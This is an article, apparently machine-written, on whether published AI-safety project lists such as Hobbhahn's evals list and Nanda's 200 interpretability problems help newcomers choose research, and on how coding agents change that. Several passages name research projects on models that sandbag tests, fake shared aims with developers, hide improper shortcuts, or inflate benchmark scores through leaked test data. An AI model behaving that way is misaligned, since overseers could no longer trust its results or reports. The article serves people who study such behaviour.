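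Two projects on inflated scores look promising for the same reason. In one, a newcomer trains copies of a model on different amounts of information about an eval. One copy is trained on only a description, another on a description and a worked example, and a third on the entire test set. The differences in their scores show how much each kind of leak helps. The newcomer has to start with an eval the model hasn't already seen, which probably means writing a new one. Hobbhahn and a colleague rate the project as easy to medium and estimate that it would take 2–12 weeks.

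The other project is a contest over a secret test. One team writes the test and publishes some information about it, as many benchmark makers do. A second team uses that information to train a model to score as high as possible, and submits it once, without feedback along the way. Repeating this with more or less information would show how much a benchmark's makers can safely reveal. To tell cheating from real improvement, the teams would also need to test the trained model on other tasks that require the same skill.

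## Do published project lists help people choose research problems?

Project lists seem to help newcomers get started, but there is little evidence that they help people choose important problems. The best record comes from mechanistic interpretability, where Neel Nanda published the list that Hobbhahn set out to copy.

Lawrence Chan, then at ARC Evals (now METR), argued for such lists in 2023. He thought interpretability had become so popular partly because Nanda, Callum McDougall and others had supplied plenty of concrete project ideas and teaching material, and that capability evals and research on deceptive AI had no real equivalent. Hobbhahn's list filled much of that gap two years later.

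Chan thought many newcomers proposed research agendas in subjects they didn't know well enough. As a rough minimum, he wanted people writing these lists to have done one project good enough for a conference paper and an academic review of a related area. This is not much of a worry for the evals list, because many of its contributors work on evals professionally.

Chan's main claim is harder to check, because Nanda's software library and teaching material could have drawn people in without the list. Chan and Hobbhahn had both given Nanda feedback on the list's introduction, so neither was a detached observer.

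### Nanda's 200 problems

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) is a series of posts, each on one area of the field. A post explains why the area matters, gives research tips and lists problems, with Nanda's favourites starred. He also graded the problems from A to D, though he called the grades, and especially the time estimates, very rough guesses.

| Grade | Nanda's estimate | Example |
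|---|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks, after learning the basics | Work out how a small model sorts a list of fixed length |
| B | At least several weeks | Work out how a model completes a three-letter acronym |
| C | Easily two to three months | Work out how a model recalls facts |
| D | None, because the idea still needs a lot of planning | Find out whether smooth improvement in large models is really many small jumps averaged together |

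Nanda chose problems that a beginner could make progress on. He said many other important directions were less concrete and that he had not focused on them. Even so, only about a fifth of the problems are rated A, the beginner level.

Jay Bailey, a reader, copied the problems into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* so that people could sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. The spreadsheet has separate columns for finished work and work in progress. According to their notes, one student attempted a problem for a BlueDot course, and another planned to do one for a bachelor's thesis.

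The only full count comes from a betting market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). When the market opened in July 2023, 12 problems had existing work. On 1 January 2025 its creator counted 29 and settled the market at 14%. That figure assumes 200 problems, but by then a second version of the spreadsheet, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had split the list into 339, which lowers the share to under 9%.

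The true figure could be higher, because the spreadsheet records only what people report in a comment, and someone who spent a week on a beginner problem for practice had little reason to comment. But a problem with "existing work" isn't necessarily solved. According to one note, a student project may be a partial solution, and according to another, a paper "may tackle" the problem. Some of the researchers whose work is linked may never have seen Nanda's list.

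A September 2025 copy of Bailey's spreadsheet better shows which problems people chose. About 19 of the first 98 problems had existing work, including eight of the 13 with a plain A grade but only 11 of the other 85. This fits beginners using the grades to choose, although easy problems are also quicker for anyone to finish.

More than half of the 19 were about small models trained on algorithmic tasks such as sorting or addition. Nanda had said from the start that such projects were great practice but less useful than studying real language models. By September 2025 he was advising newcomers to avoid them once they had moved beyond practice projects, and he listed them among the field's past fads, citing his own work as the example. The list probably worked well as a set of exercises but less well as a guide to where the field was going.

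### How quickly does a list go out of date?

On 18 July 2024 Apollo's interpretability team published Sharkey's *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (2024) to replace Nanda's list. Apollo Research said that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field, but that it was over a year and a half old and many of its ideas no longer reflected the frontier. The team had drawn up the new ideas while deciding what to work on next, and had more than it could use.

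Nanda agreed in the comments. When somebody suggested adding a warning to the top of the old posts, he admitted that he had been putting off an update. The next day he added a note saying he no longer recommended the list "as a reliable source of problems worth working on". He gave sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate, hopefully meaningful features, as an example of what the list lacked.

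After Nanda added the note, at least five people, three of them in 2025, still put their names down in the part of the spreadsheet that covers the first 98 problems. One signed up for five-digit addition, for which the spreadsheet had linked to an explanation from October 2023. That needn't be a waste for someone who wants to practise, but the list would have been a poor guide for someone hoping to contribute something new.

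Replacing the list in July 2024 with one about sparse autoencoders would not have helped for long. Fourteen months later, Nanda thought that making small improvements to sparse autoencoders was also a fad, and that it was nearly over. He still recommended using them as a tool, but not as the reason for a project.

One way to keep a project list current is to tie it to a recurring deadline. Nanda's call for people to supervise, *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, included a list of research areas, starting with models that reason at length before they answer. A new round of applications gives him a reason to reconsider which areas are worth pursuing. The evals list has no such deadline, and although readers can suggest corrections in the comments, someone still has to notice what has changed and rewrite the entry.

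### Which of the problems matter?

The evals list labels projects by difficulty and time but not by importance. In a course page on choosing research questions, the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, recommends a checklist from clinical medicine that says a good question should be feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. The evals list's labels help readers judge feasibility, and readers can decide for themselves what interests them. It is much harder for a beginner to tell whether a project is new or would matter if it worked.

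Other organisations have shown which ideas they consider important in different ways. Redwood Research published a batch of less polished proposals and said that each excited at least one of its researchers. Anthropic's alignment team asked its members to describe directions they thought important, many of which the team lacked the capacity to pursue, and published the results in 2025 as a "tasting menu". Readers can learn from both lists that an experienced person cares about an idea, but not how highly that person would rank it.

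In 2023, three researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to rank about 300 possible projects for reducing existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction. They spent between a few minutes and an hour on each project, about 100 hours in all. They published 20 and named five as especially promising, but left out some of their favourites because these were confidential, sensitive or particularly risky.

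They had limited confidence in the ranking. They thought there was a roughly 40% chance that they would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of research, about the same rate as in their previous round. That would mean dropping about eight of the 20. Their ideas were for people who might found an organisation and could lose years to a wrong choice, whereas a poor choice of starter project wastes a few weeks.

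At the same pace of 20 minutes per idea, someone could rank the 48 rated entries on the evals list in 16 hours. The ranking would be unreliable and might lead everyone to choose the same three projects. It would still be worth having, because the newcomers who rely on the list are the least able to rank the projects themselves.

### Easy to start, hard to do well

A sharper criticism is that a list of easy projects encourages people to build evals nobody needs. An AI researcher made this argument about the whole field in a 2024 thread, complaining that many proposals seemed to exist because something had to be done and an eval was something. The critic judged an idea by four tests, and often saw ideas that failed all of them:

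- researchers can measure the property rigorously, with few arbitrary choices that could tilt the result
- the eval shows progress over a wide range of ability, and not only whether a model has passed one threshold
- the ability is clearly worrying, even to people who aren't already concerned about AI catastrophe
- a bad result would lead somebody to do something useful

Entries on *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* vary in how well they do on these tests. "Coherence horizon", a medium project of one to three months, would measure how long an agent keeps making progress on a very hard open-ended task. It does well on the second test because the time can keep growing as models improve, but the editors concede that the measurement may be somewhat subjective. The many ideas for testing AI research skills do badly on the third, since the critic thought automated machine-learning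 research worried only people who already believed in the danger. That seems too strict, because a company that wants to know how soon its models could speed up its own research has a good reason to measure this, whatever the public thinks.

The fourth test is the most awkward, because the list has no rated project on what should follow from a result.

The critic also expected the quality of evals to vary enormously, as it does in other sciences, and worried that the ease of starting hid this. Hobbhahn's documents acknowledge the difficulty in places. One entry asks for a realistic demonstration in which an agent doing an ordinary software task finds an improper shortcut and hides it, without being told to scheme. He estimates that this would take a month, but adds that a post reporting three months of failed attempts would also be useful, as evidence that current alignment methods work decently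 well. Telling beginners that a negative result counts is good, but the gap between the two figures gives little reason to trust the estimate.

The critic still supported evals work and funding for talented people to do it, but wanted them to approach it differently. A project list could help if every entry included a sentence on who would act on the result.

### Can a list replace a mentor?

Chan thought too few junior researchers found full-time safety jobs, and blamed mainly a lack of mentors, then a shortage of concrete projects. Nanda also warned in 2022 that good research was hard to learn without a mentor, and that he had little time to be one.

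Nanda's later advice explains why. Like a list, a mentor can suggest an idea, but a mentor can also find the flaw in a result, point out a skill the student didn't know was missing, and say when to give up. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. People entirely new to interpretability often publish at a top conference after a few months with him at MATS, although they are a selected group and typically work full-time.

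A list can at least make a mentor easier to find. Nanda tells newcomers to write to the junior researchers who did most of the work on a paper, and to start with a question about the paper or a project idea. Someone partway through a project from the evals list already has such a question, and some entries include the name of a person to contact.

He has also become much less concerned with finding the right first problem. His September 2025 guide gives newcomers at most a month for the basics, followed by two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop a project after each sprint unless it is going very well. Coming up with good ideas is among the slowest skills to learn, so he tells beginners to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. On this view, a project list substitutes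 for a beginner's own judgement, and they should need it less after a few months.

Duplicated work matters little at that stage. The evals editors explicitly accept it only for moving benchmarks into Inspect, and even there they advise people to ask first. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment (a model trained to write insecure code starts to misbehave much more broadly) decided not to track who was working on their own list of follow-up ideas, because most of the problems were so open-ended that separate groups would probably do different things. That works less well for entries with a single obvious method, which beginners tend to choose.

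### What AI agents change

METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. When Hobbhahn posted the evals list in March 2025, the figure was about one hour.

Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so it already covers the shortest projects on the list. METR also found that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will reach a 40-hour week in early 2027. The comparison probably understates the change, because METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, while the list's shortest projects are meant for newcomers, who are slower.

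The editors anticipated some of this. One easy entry is to explain when and why models deliberately do badly on a test, and another is to come up with more situations in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. For both, the editors suggested that language models could do part of the work, such as inventing scenarios and classifying the results. An agent can also move a benchmark into Inspect and check its work against the published scores. Projects like these now contribute much less to the field than they did, because an experienced evaluator can hand several to agents in an afternoon.

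Unlike METR's longest tasks, many questions in evals don't have answers that a computer or a person can check. An agent can write a thousand questions about power-seeking overnight, but someone still has to check that they measure what they are meant to, and the model that graded the Anthropic dataset didn't help with that. If an agent fails half the time on long tasks, the person in charge also has to know which attempts failed.

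It is less clear how agents affect what people learn from the same projects. Nanda's 2025 guide has arguments on both sides. He thought his trainees had become strikingly better within six months, and credited much of this to better language models. He told newcomers to use models throughout their research. But he also told them not to copy code from a model while working through tutorials, and thought coding agents were tempting but bad for learning. If a model had written most of the code for an important experiment, he recommended rewriting that code by hand before publishing.

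He expected his advice on learning with models to become outdated quickly, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. He has beginners start by learning to write and debug experiments, because they find out within minutes or hours whether an experiment works. Learning to choose what to do next takes weeks, and learning to have good ideas takes months. A newcomer who leaves the coding to an agent could finish many more projects and get more practice at choosing, but might never learn to recognize a broken experiment. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone checks the work, which makes mentors more valuable than before.

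Agents also make a finished project a weaker credential. Nanda calls good public research the best evidence a candidate can offer because it is hard to fake, but a simple replication or a ported benchmark is no longer hard to fake. An employer would learn more from a candidate's account of why they picked the question, what they checked by hand, and which of the agent's results they threw out.
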